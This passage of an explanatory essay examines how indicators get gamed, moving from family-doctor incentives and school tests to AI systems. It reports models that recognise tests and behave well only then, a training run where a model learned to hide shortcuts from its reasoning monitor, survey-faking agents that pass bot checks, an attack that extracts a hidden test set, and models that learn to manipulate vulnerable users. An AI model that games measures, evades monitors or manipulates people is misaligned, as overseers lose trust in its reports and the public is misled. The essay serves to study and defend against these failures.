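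General Electric's separation was also rather weak, because the manager who heard about an employee's problems in one meeting still had a say over pay in another, and would probably have remembered the problems. A company could get closer to NASA's system by giving employees a mentor who has no influence over their pay and keeps their conversations confidential.

### What happened when UK family doctors lost their payments

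In 2004 the UK's National Health Service began paying family doctors according to how many of their patients received particular kinds of care. The scheme, the Quality and Outcomes Framework, had more than 100 indicators, and practices supplied the figures from their own medical records. In 2014 the health service stopped paying for some of the indicators, but doctors could still provide and record that care.

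Minchin, Roland and colleagues (2018), in *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives*, compared 12 indicators that lost their payments with six that kept them, using records from 2010 to 2017. The records came from 2,819 English practices with more than 20 million patients. Minchin and colleagues found an immediate fall in all 12, while the other six changed little, as Pulse reported. Three of the falls show how uneven the effect was:

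| Indicator that lost its payment | Fall in the first year | How the information gets into the record |
|---|---|---|
| Lifestyle advice for patients with high blood pressure | 62 points | Someone at the practice enters it |
| Thyroid tests for patients with an underactive thyroid | 12 points | Automatically, from the laboratory |
| Controlled cholesterol in patients with heart disease | 11 points | Automatically, from the laboratory |

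Doctors may have kept giving lifestyle advice without recording it. That wouldn't explain the change in laboratory tests, because the results would have appeared in the record anyway. The University of Dundee's *Removal of GP incentives associated with decline in quality of care* reports that Bruce Guthrie, who led the study, concluded that some care really had changed.

The laboratory tests allow a rough guess at how much of the fall in recorded advice was real. If doctors cut back on advice by the same 12 points as thyroid tests, the other 50 points, or about four-fifths of the fall, came from changes in record-keeping. But a busy doctor can skip a conversation more easily than a routine blood test, so the real decline in advice may have been larger. Doctors may also have recorded some advice before 2014 that they barely gave, in which case the earlier figure was inflated and the fall partly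 corrected it.

Scotland abolished the whole scheme in 2016, while England kept it. Daniel Morales and colleagues compared the two countries in the *BMJ* in 2023 and found that, three years after the change, 10 of 16 indicators had become significantly worse in Scotland relative to England. The share of patients with serious mental illness who had a recorded care plan was down by 40 percentage points, which could largely reflect changes in record-keeping. But the share of patients with high blood pressure who had it under control was also down, by 14 points.

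Even that figure is ambiguous, because a patient without a recent reading counts as uncontrolled. Doctors may have measured blood pressure less often, or patients' blood pressure may have risen. A survey that measured a random sample of patients in both countries could help distinguish the two.

The payments had rewarded record-keeping as well as care. When they stopped, the health service lost some of the care and much of its ability to see what was happening. This is a serious problem with removing the money to make an indicator diagnostic again, at least where the people being measured also keep the records. One remedy is to pay a small fee for each completed record, whatever it shows, much as the FAA rewards pilots for reporting. Another is to use data that don't depend on anyone's effort, such as laboratory results.

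A health service could also choose at random which practices lose a payment, as one of the researchers suggested in *What Happens When Pay for Performance Incentives Are Withdrawn?*, an interview about the study. The practices that keep the payment would then provide a fair comparison to measure the effect of withdrawal.

### How stakes return

People outside an organization can attach stakes to data that it collected for its own use. In 2010 the *Los Angeles Times* obtained years of test scores from the city's school district under a public records law. It hired an economist to estimate how much each teacher had improved students' scores, and published ratings of about 6,000 teachers by name. The district had not used the scores to rate its teachers. An organization that doesn't want its data used for rankings has to consider what it stores as well as what it publishes. If the district had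 tested only a sample of each teacher's students, the newspaper would have had much less data for rating individual teachers.

Governments also change how they use a measure. In England's phonics check, children aged five and six read 40 real and invented words aloud to a teacher. Manheim notes that its designers meant it to identify children at risk of reading problems, but that it quickly became a way of judging teachers and schools. In the first two years, teachers knew that the pass mark was 32, and far more children scored exactly 32 than 31. The government then stopped announcing the pass mark in advance. This made it harder to raise a child's score just enough to pass, but schools still had a stake in the results.

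Manheim also describes how American insurers use psychiatric diagnoses to decide which treatments to pay for. If an insurer covers treatment for panic disorder but not for generalized anxiety disorder, a clinician may record the diagnosis that gets the patient treated. The clinician may be acting kindly, but anyone who counts cases of panic disorder from those records will get the wrong number.

An organization can write a measure's permitted uses into a contract or a law, so that a new manager can't quietly add another. If it only needs an average, it can also avoid collecting names or results for individual units. This protection is stronger, because nobody can link a reward to a result that was never collected.

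### Weakening the link without cutting it

An indicator that never affects a decision is useless. But if it does affect decisions, anyone who cares about those decisions has some reason to influence it. It helps to split the reward per point into two parts:

$$\text{reward per point} = \text{change in the decision per point} \times \text{what that change is worth to the actor}$$

If no decision depends on an indicator, nobody has a reason to game it or even to measure it. The close-call data in Washington came near to this. It is better to reduce how much the decision matters to the people who can influence the indicator, or how far each of them can move it. A report to NASA can lead to a new chart for every pilot without affecting the career of the pilot who sent it. England's National Reference Test can change grades across the country, but a single school can barely move the result.

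Other arrangements leave more of an incentive in place:

| What the indicator leads to | Incentive that remains | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A national policy, with no results for single units | Very little for a unit, but plenty for a minister | It can't show which unit needs help |
| An inspection when a result is poor | Strong for a unit with something to hide | Inspections are expensive |
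| Extra money when a result is poor | To look worse than it is | Money goes to units that exaggerate |
| A fixed reward for reaching a standard | To reach the standard and then stop | Good units have no reason to improve |
| Advice from someone with no say over pay | Weak, if the adviser keeps quiet | Nobody has to follow the advice |

A poor result can trigger an inspection, with any penalty based on what the inspectors find. This works best when inspectors also visit some places at random. Suppose a badly run hospital faces a penalty of 50 if inspectors discover its problems. If they visit only hospitals with poor results, a hospital that fakes a good result avoids the whole penalty. If they also visit a random 20% of the others, faking reduces its expected penalty by only $0.8 \times 50 = 40$. A well-run hospital has little reason to fake results because it has little to fear from a visit.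 The worst hospitals still have the strongest incentive to fake them, and random visits would have to be very common to remove most of that incentive.

Manheim recommends fixed standards because they remove the reason to chase an extreme score. But he also cites the limit on airline crews' duty hours, which airlines came to treat as a target, scheduling crews as close to it as they could. Crews may have worked longer than they did before anyone measured their hours.

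Manheim suggests using results more gently within an organization, by identifying who is doing well and who is struggling and asking the first group to mentor the second. Some people will still want to look good, but they gain much less from it than they would from a bonus.

Whether to collect results for each institution depends on the decision they will inform. A government can use a national average to find out whether children read better than they did ten years ago, without learning any school's result. To find the one dangerous hospital, it needs results for each hospital. That hospital has a reason to hide its problems, so the government will also have to pay inspectors to visit.

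## Whether an AI system can learn what is withheld from it

So far, the party trying to raise an indicator has been a person or an organization, but it could also be an AI system, such as one that tutors students or schedules operations, if someone trains, selects or instructs it to raise a measured quantity. Anyone who wants to withhold a second measure from such a system first has to know what is doing the optimizing.

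### Training, choosing and acting

Training automatically adjusts a system's internal settings, many times over, to raise a score. It can optimize only for what the score includes. If a developer trains a tutoring system on practice exams and never feeds in the results of a secure reading test, training can't steer the system toward that test.

A developer can fit an AI system to a secure test without meaning to. Developers usually train several versions and keep the best. If they use results from the secure test to choose, the version they keep will tend to suit that test, even though nobody trained any version on it.

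Once a system is in use, it may also work as an agent, pursuing a goal by taking actions such as searching the web or sending messages. An agent told to raise reading scores could look for the secure test's questions itself.

| What does the optimizing | How a withheld measure can reach it | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The questions are in the text it learns from, or the measure enters the training score by mistake | Privately written questions, and a check on everything that enters the score |
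| The developer's choice among versions | The developer sees the results and keeps whatever did well | Fewer readings, or a fresh sample each time |
| An agent in use | It finds the questions, or recognizes a test | A sample drawn after the work is done |

A ministry that forbids a company to train on a held-out measure also has to limit how often the company sees the results, because the company's AI system can learn about the measure from those results too.

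### How a fixed sample leaks through its scores

Machine learning developers commonly set aside part of their data, the hold-out set, to test a finished system. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains why this test becomes less reliable with reuse. The first score is a fair estimate because the developer built the system without reference to the hold-out set. If the developer then changes the system in response to the score, the new version depends partly on which cases happened to be in the sample. The usual margin of error may be wrong when the new version is tested on the same set, because it assumes no such dependence.

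An attack described by Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, shows how far this can go without any skill at all. Suppose a custodian holds 2,000 yes-or-no answers that are pure coin tosses, so nobody can really predict more than half of them. The attacker:

1. submits a set of 2,000 random guesses and reads its score;
2. repeats this with new random guesses, 40 times in all;
3. keeps the sets that scored above 50%;
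4. answers each question the way most of the kept sets answered it.

With $n$ questions, luck typically moves a random set's score by about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, which is 1.1 percentage points here. The sets that beat 50% do so by $1/\sqrt{2\pi n}$ on average, or 0.9 points. Each kept set is therefore right very slightly more often than it is wrong, and a majority vote adds up these slight advantages. If $m$ sets take part in the vote, the gain is about

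$$\frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}$$

About half of $k$ readings produce winners, so $m = k/2$. An attacker can also use the losing sets by reversing every answer in them, which makes $m = k$. The table compares both methods with simply submitting the best single set again:

| Readings of the same 2,000 answers | Best single set | Vote among winners | Vote among winners and reversed losers |
|---|---|---|---|
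| 40 | 2.4 points | 3.2 points | 4.5 points |
| 400 | 3.3 points | 10 points | 14 points |

All of these gains are noise. On 2,000 new questions, every method would score 50% on average.

Keeping the sample secret doesn't prevent the attack. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the attacker guessed 12,000 answers without knowing which 4,000 counted toward the score. The final guesses did well on those 4,000 and no better than chance on the rest.

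An AI system running a national service could in principle do the same to a survey panel without finding out who was on it. Suppose that in each round it sends every household one of two equally useful letters, chosen at random. Each household is always satisfied by one letter and never by the other. After 400 rounds, the system sends each household the letter that had tended to coincide with high panel scores when that household received it. Satisfaction rises on the panel and doesn't change elsewhere. Real households are less consistent than this, so the attack would need many more rounds.

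Developers' reuse of test sets has done much less damage than is mathematically possible. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that popular test sets would quickly become useless if the worst case were typical. When researchers built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, systems scored lower on them. But *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that the systems that did better on the old sets also did better on the new ones, and that reuse explained little or none of the drop. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little sign of damage from reuse in more than a hundred prediction competitions on the website Kaggle.

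One likely reason is that most developers do something close to submitting the best single set, and the gain from that grows very slowly. An automated system that continuously tries variations and combines the winners would be much closer to Blum and Hardt's attacker, so these results from human competitors are only modestly reassuring.

### Telling developers less

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reveals a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Each success makes the next one harder, so the attacker gets only a few useful readings. In their simulation, the remaining error was about as large as what the best single set would gain by luck. In the example above, that would be roughly 3 points after 400 readings, instead of 10 or 14.

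The mathematical guarantee is weaker than the simulation result. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), guaranteeing an error of one percentage point takes about a million cases. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) presents a randomized version with a better error rate, which reduces the number to about 100,000 by the same rough estimate. The Ladder also fails if a participant can open a new account for each attempt. A government using it would have to treat a company, its subsidiaries and any other firm that resells the same system as one participant.

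Dwork and colleagues proposed a different remedy, Thresholdout, for developers who also have data they may study freely. The developer submits a version, and the custodian compares the version's average score on the open data with its average on the hold-out set. If the two are close, the custodian says only that they are close. Otherwise, the custodian gives the hold-out average with random noise added. The number of questions the custodian can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the hold-out set, as long as large gaps don't come up too often.

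A simpler method, also from Dwork and colleagues, shows why short answers leak so little. For a version chosen in advance, the chance that a random sample of 2,000 is off by more than 5 points is at most $2e^{-2 \times 0.05^2 \times 2000}$, or 0.009%. A developer who gets 40 yes-or-no answers could see any of $2^{40}$ sequences, about a trillion, and each could lead to a different final version, which is far too many to guarantee anything. If the custodian instead answers only "no problem" or "warning", and stops after the first warning, only 41 sequences are possible, since the warning comes at one of the 40 checks or never. The chance that the final version's score is off by more than 5 points is then at most $41 \times 0.009\%$, or about 0.4%.

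These remedies suit a custodian dealing with developers better than an office publishing statistics. An office that used the Ladder for a public indicator would publish every record high but no declines. It can instead give developers restricted answers during the year and publish the full result once, or draw a new sample.

### What a fresh sample leaves open

A fresh sample stops this form of leakage completely, because the winning guesses fitted chance features of the old sample and the new sample has different ones. Many official surveys already replace some or all of their households each time, so they have this protection even though it wasn't designed to guard against AI.

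Random sampling doesn't stop a developer from learning what the survey asks. Suppose a health survey asks people whether they spoke to a clinician in the past month, as a sign of whether they can get care. A scheduling system that gives everyone a two-minute call with a clinician will do well in every sample, because the call changes everyone's answer.

Suppose 40 versions of the scheduling system are equally good for patients but differ in how much they raise the survey answer without improving care, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Sampling error adds a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The highest-scoring version will then score about $2.16 \times \sqrt{2^2 + 1.1^2} \approx 5$ points above the average. A fresh sample would remove about 1.2 of those points. The other 3.8 would recur in every new sample, and a ministry could easily mistake them for confirmation that the version works.

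The custodian also has to change the questions or compare the survey with a measure that the same trick doesn't affect, such as how long people with a particular illness wait for treatment.

### When the test is in the training data

Developers of image-recognition systems learned about a hold-out set mostly through its scores. Systems trained on huge amounts of public text can learn a test's questions and answers directly from that text, a problem known as contamination.

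The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. A system has to write a fix without seeing the tests used to grade it. But the projects had published the original fixes, and AI developers use such projects to train their models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes using one of the company's models to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. Google's model did this for one problem given only the problem's identification number.

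OpenAI also had engineers check 138 problems that an earlier model had often failed. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, usually because the tests required something the task hadn't mentioned, such as a particular function name. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If solving those problems takes inside knowledge, a system without it can't score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

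These faulty problems helped expose the contamination. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning included an unstated requirement that appeared in the software's release notes. An examiner could deliberately include a few questions whose official answers can't be worked out without seeing the answer key, and leave them out of the reported score. Getting several of them right would suggest that the test-taker had seen the key.

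In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. Some tests rejected correct solutions, while others passed incomplete ones.

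OpenAI had found much less contamination in SWE-bench Pro, and no model could recite a complete fix. Coding systems also became far more capable during those months, so much of the rise is probably real. But if 30% of the tasks are broken, a system that scores 80% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark.

OpenAI now wants more tests that experts write privately. It cites its own GDPval, in which professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the answers. Writing tests this way costs more but keeps the questions out of public text. A developer that runs the test can still see the questions, so an outside custodian remains useful.

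Some researchers build dynamic benchmarks, which are renewed by adding questions that current systems get wrong. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a proof that progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds. Dynamic benchmarks are also a poor model for an indicator, because questions chosen because the last system got them wrong aren't a representative sample of any subject. An office that renews its questions should draw them from the same subject matter each time, whether or not AI systems can answer them.

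### Systems that recognize a test

A system that can tell when someone is testing it can behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen's cars did, even if it doesn't know the questions. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario it is given. It found that metagaming had increased in tests of alignment and capability, and in games. Metagaming is harmless in itself, but a system would need it to evade monitoring, and it may not always be visible in what the model writes.

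Developers now check their own models for evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, has a section on both in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Making tests rare doesn't do much to stop an AI system from gaming them. Suppose one in every 1,000 calls to an AI-run benefits helpline comes from a tester, and some clue, such as an unusually tidy story, appears in 90% of test calls and 1% of ordinary ones. Only about 8% of the calls with the clue are tests, but a system that gave good service only when it noticed the clue would still pass 90% of the tests while serving about 1.1% of callers well.

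Checking real calls is a better protection than making test calls more realistic. The custodian picks a random sample of last month's callers and finds out whether they received the money they were owed. The system can't identify the sampled callers during their calls because nobody has drawn the sample yet. This works as long as the system can't alter its records or influence the callers afterwards.

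### Random weights and a single system everywhere

Drawing an indicator's weights at random may not protect it from gaming by an AI system as it can with people. Ederer and colleagues showed that random weights lead a manager to balance effort across the measured tasks only if the manager is averse to risk. AI developers often use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions. Its standard form maximizes the average reward without penalizing variation in it, so the resulting system may not be averse to risk.

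Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, set out the mathematics. Let $\eta$ list how often a system takes each action in each situation, counting later actions for less, and let $R$ list the reward for each. The system's average total reward is the sum of the products, $\eta \cdot R$. If a coin toss decides $R$ after the system has acted, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\eta \cdot R] = \eta \cdot \mathbb{E}[R]$$

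The system therefore does the same thing it would do if the ministry announced fixed weights equal to the averages, which are 2 for each of the hospital manager's two tasks.

Fixed weights that miss part of the goal are also risky. Karwowski and colleagues trained systems on imperfect rewards in thousands of small simulated worlds. In 19.3% of their experiments, stronger optimization first improved the true goal and then made it worse. They suggest stopping the optimization early, or training the system to do as well as possible under the worst case among the rewards that might be the true one. A developer could also make a system cautious by rewarding the logarithm of its score, so that it hedges as the cautious manager did. However, a ministry that sets the indicator usually doesn't control the training.

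A company that runs many hospitals has less reason to be cautious if the ministry tosses a separate coin for each one. With 1,000 hospitals, if the company's system does only the easier task everywhere, its average payment will almost certainly be within 1 of the expected 24. If the ministry instead tosses one coin for all of them, the average will be either 36 or 12. A single toss therefore keeps more of the risk that makes the method work, at least for a cautious company.

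Secrecy and spot checks still work on a system that optimizes only for the average, as long as the expected penalty for cheating exceeds the gain.

A single school can barely move a national average, but one AI system may act on many schools at once. If a company's tutor works in 40% of schools, a drilling trick that adds 20 points in each raises the average by 8 points. Copies of one model will tend to find the same trick without communicating, so a government should count how many schools use the underlying model rather than how many companies sell it.

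If every school uses the same system, there is also no comparison group. If some randomly chosen schools go without it, or use a different one, the held-out test can at least show whether its gains are real.

### A penalty that reached the wrong text

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble, such as a plan to make a program pass its tests without solving the problem. The reasoning is useful for diagnosis only while training does not reward the model for changing what it writes, so the training score should not depend on the reasoning.

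*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally broke the firewall between a penalty for taking shortcuts and the model's written reasoning, so the penalty applied to the reasoning too. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A model penalized for mentioning a shortcut in its reasoning can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by leaving it out of its reasoning. Training reinforces whichever keeps the score higher, so the model can learn to omit the shortcut without any intention to deceive. Pilots who feared punishment had the same two options before NASA took over their reports.

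Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's safety report. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. Solutions with the typical features of a shortcut became 26% more common during training. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the model's reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about shortcuts in the first run.

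If the 26% is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts left out of the reasoning rose from 11 to 46, while those visible in it fell from 89 to 80, so a person who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking.

Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning, but a written policy didn't prevent the accident. A government that relies on a firewall should require the company to record every quantity that enters the training score, and have an outsider check that record against the training software.

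### From benchmarks to societal indicators

A developer can run a benchmark hundreds of times a day, but most official surveys produce a result once a month or once a year. If a fixed panel of 2,000 people gave one reading a year, voting among the winners would gain about 1.6 points after ten years, which is less than the survey's ordinary margin of error. If the office put the panel's results on a daily dashboard, an attacker would have 400 readings in little more than a year. Frequent publication, which people usually count as a virtue in an official statistic, is a weakness for one that has to serve as a check. (A developer who can imitate the survey with AI-written answers could practise on those as often as they like.)

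Societal indicators are also noisier than benchmarks. When a system's score on a fixed coding test rises, the rise comes from a change in the system. A national reading average can rise because of a new curriculum or a change in who takes the test. This makes it harder for a developer to learn from the average which version of a system worked, but also harder for an auditor to notice that a system has been gaming the average.

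Benchmark contamination, in which an AI system has seen the test during training, is only partly a problem for societal indicators. Statistical offices often publish their questionnaires, so it is safest to assume that AI systems trained on public text have already learned many of the standard questions about wellbeing, crime and health. A secure reading test is as vulnerable as any benchmark, since a leaked answer key lets a student or a system score well without learning anything. But a question about whether someone feels safe at night has no answer key, so a system that knows the wording can still shift the result only by influencing how people reply or by changing how safe they feel.

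## Whether an AI system can change the answers or the people measured

An office can keep a survey's questions, sample and dates secret, but that only stops someone who needs to know who is in the sample. Suppose a company's AI assistant handles council services in a city of two million, and the company earns a bonus when more residents tell a secret survey of 2,000 people that they feel safe at night. If a persuasive conversation costs five cents, reaching only the sample would cost $100 and reaching every resident would cost $100,000. A company with a large contract could afford that, and if its assistant already talks to residents, persuading them would add almost nothing to its costs.

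The figure could then rise in three ways without any street becoming safer:

- An AI system fills in the survey while posing as residents who feel safe.
- The assistant tells real residents that crime is falling, whether or not it is, and their answers change.
- The assistant advises people to stay at home after dark. They do feel safer, because they no longer go out.

A fresh sample wouldn't expose the false reassurance or the advice to stay in.

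### AI agents that answer surveys

Many online surveys rely on people who sign up to answer for money. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent to take such surveys. It gave each invented respondent an age, income, party and home state, kept a record of earlier answers, and could imitate human typing. Running on OpenAI's o4-mini model, it passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of questions meant to catch bots and careless people. It nearly always declined when asked to do things that few people can, such as recite the US Constitution. Completing a survey cost about five cents, while a standard one might pay $1.50.

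Westwood also tried adding an instruction to favour the Republican Party. The share of invented respondents who chose the Republican candidate for president in 2028 rose from 38% to 97%, though they reported about the same mix of party loyalties as before. If a share $f$ of all answers are fake, the result moves by

$$\text{shift} = f \times (\text{average fake answer} - \text{average real answer})$$

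so a few one-sided answers can matter in a close race. Adding 52 answers for the trailing candidate to a poll of 1,600 people cancels a lead of just over three points. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 fake respondents would have changed the leader in national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign.

To save time, Westwood generated the answers for these experiments without the software that types them into a web page, and he didn't test whether the agent could avoid detection in a working survey panel. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that this is much harder, because good panels track each member's identity, devices and past behaviour. One of them works for Prolific, which supplies survey participants, and another used to advise it, but the objection is sound. If a panel of 100,000 members picks 1,600 at random for a poll, someone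 would need about 3,250 accounts, each with a believable history, to get 52 fake respondents into it.

### How common the agents are

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 tests for AI on seven platforms and on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept the five tests that real people rarely failed but commercial AI agents often did. In person, 2.4% of people failed at least one of the five. Online, the share ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Prolific's figure did not differ significantly from the in-person figure. These figures can overstate AI use, because a person who looks up or pastes an answer can also fail.

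*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 study led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific, found far fewer agents among 5,200 respondents. It flagged 11–16% on MTurk and at most 1% on every other platform, and the flagged answers looked more like those of older scripted bots than of modern AI. Differences in quality among human respondents harmed the data several times more than the agents did. Prolific funded the study, and Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports Westwood's objection that outsiders can't examine the detection tool. The tool flagged none of 124 surveys completed by humans, but that result is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 2.4%, so the tool can't distinguish a platform with 1% AI agents from one with none.

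The numbers may be so low because an agent that evades detection costs more to run than a survey pays. Independent experts built six agents for Zhang and colleagues without seeing the survey, and the tests detected all six every time. The tests never detected a seventh agent, whose designer knew all the tests and could practise on them, but it took 22.5 minutes and $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1.

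This suggests that it's worth keeping the tests secret and changing them often. It's less reassuring about anyone who wants to change a result rather than earn the dollar. At $6.23 each, 52 fake answers cost $324, though that person would also have to get the accounts. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) add in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* that AI is quickly getting cheaper and that operators can learn which behaviour to hide from every published set of tests.

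### Removing fake respondents

In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) ran nine ready-made agents through a survey 40 times each. Three ran on the researchers' own computer for the price of electricity, and the others cost from $0.04 to $1.81 per survey. No single check caught all nine agents. Their results imply that combining Google's reCAPTCHA score, a log of attempts to paste text, and an instruction that human readers couldn't see would have caught every run, although nobody had adjusted these agents to evade the checks.

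Logging paste attempts to detect bots also flags people. In a Prolific pilot described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026), 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. They weren't bots, though some may have wanted an AI system to write the answer, which is also a problem.

In Rilla and colleagues' comparison, AI agents differed most from humans in their written answers. Yet *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) reports that detectors performed close to chance at identifying surveys completed by agents. Its method, which compares all of a respondent's answers, raised the probability of ranking an AI respondent as more suspicious than a human one from 61% to 75%. Both results can hold because Rilla and colleagues compared group averages, so an office could learn that its survey contains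 AI answers without knowing which ones to delete.

Deleting valid responses also harms a survey. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, compared three screening methods on 11,114 American respondents. Removing bogus respondents generally helped, but matching people to a list of registered voters increased error because it threw out valid answers. Some checks seem less likely to exclude real people. In a trial for *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025), 181 of 182 managers solved a puzzle based on a moving image.

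*The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) recommends recruiting widely for a first study and inviting back only the people who gave good data. That suits a psychology experiment better than a national indicator, since the people invited back may differ from the rest. Face scans or eye tracking could make faking responses harder, but Tchernichovski and Jacoby expect undocumented workers and political minorities to be among the most likely to refuse them.

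### The nearest documented cases

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no documented case of an AI system corrupting an official statistic. Suspected cases in research can be hard to confirm. A group of psychologists suggested that bots had entered one of their datasets, but in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* they accept that the response patterns they relied on couldn't show that bots were present.

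The clearest recent example of fake respondents changing a social indicator comes from Britain, though nobody has shown that AI was involved. In April 2025 the Bible Society announced a "quiet revival" of churchgoing. YouGov polling had put the share of people in England and Wales who attended church at least monthly at 12%, up from 8% in 2018, according to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*. YouGov later found fraudulent responses in the data, and the Bible Society retracted the report on March 26, 2026, according to Pew Research Center.

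A survey of randomly chosen addresses had already cast doubt on the revival. NatCen's *No revival in sight* reports that the share of British adults who attended a Christian service weekly fell from 8% in 2018 to 5% in 2024, with no rise among the young. Fake respondents can create an apparent revival even if they don't care about religion, because careless false answers inflate the measured rate of almost anything rare. If 7% of real people attend monthly, 5% of the answers are fake, and half of the fake answers are yes, the survey will report about 9%.

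People can also invent a whole poll. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) describes how a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted in October 2026 that it had fabricated data. Major polling averages had included its results, and one organization removed 17 of its polls. Fabricating a poll requires no panel accounts, so anyone who combines surveys should ask for evidence that the interviews took place.

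### Persuading the people who answer

Official surveys that choose their own respondents are hard for bots to enter, but an AI system can still talk to those respondents. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults rate their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale. Most then spent an average of nine minutes talking with one of 19 AI models instructed to persuade them, and rated the statements again. The average conversation moved their answers by about 9 points compared with a control group. When the researchers recontacted people from one experiment a month later, 36–42% of the effect remained.

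Suppose a tenth of a country's adults had such a conversation about how well the health service was doing. A satisfaction survey the next day would show a rise of about 0.9 points, and one a month later would show a rise of about 0.4. If every adult had one, the rises would be about 9 and 4 points. The participants were paid to take part, and few people may choose to discuss politics with an AI model for nine minutes. But people already have reasons to talk to an AI tutor or benefits helpline.

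One of the methods comes close to optimizing a survey answer directly. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's stated opinion. At every turn, a second model wrote at least 12 replies, and the first picked the one with the largest predicted change. This added 2.3 points to the effect of two openly available models, but only about 0.6 points for commercial models. It also reduced the share of the open models' claims that were accurate by 2.2 points. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest.

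The inaccuracy was probably a by-product of the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent facts, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A ban on false claims might therefore protect people from misinformation without keeping AI persuasion from affecting the survey.

AI systems can change people's behaviour as well as their opinions, so asking about behaviour instead doesn't solve the problem. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

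The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and approach in one experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the other. With so few combinations, the true correlation in the first experiment could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. Still, an auditor shouldn't assume that a system that inflates one kind of measure will inflate the other equally. A behavioural measure is therefore useful alongside an opinion question, even though an AI system can influence both.

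An older experiment shows why records measure behaviour better than self-reports do. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed 61 million users a message encouraging them to vote. Robert Bond and colleagues found that adding pictures of friends who had voted raised the share of people who clicked "I Voted" by about 2 percentage points, but public voting records showed a rise of only about 0.4 points.

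### Systems trained to win approval

A system trained on people's approval can learn to manipulate them without anyone intending it, because the training reinforces whatever earns approval. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Another AI model played an audience of 20 characters, each choosing between two messages at a time, and the researchers trained each small model on the messages the majority preferred.

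The trained models usually won more of the audience's votes. They also made more false or harmful statements in 18 of 20 comparisons, as judged by a third AI model, although they were instructed to be truthful. The most striking increase was in the share of social media posts containing disinformation, which rose 189%, but only from 1.7% to 4.8%. In the two exceptions, the second model's disinformation on social media fell. Real people preferred one trained model's sales pitches 56% of the time, so what it had learned from simulated customers carried over to some extent.

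Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues reported a more worrying result in 2024, also with simulated users. Models trained on user feedback learned to manipulate the most easily influenced users, even when these were only 2% of the total, and behaved normally with everyone else. A survey average can hide this manipulation, and an auditor's test calls can miss it if none of the testers seems vulnerable.

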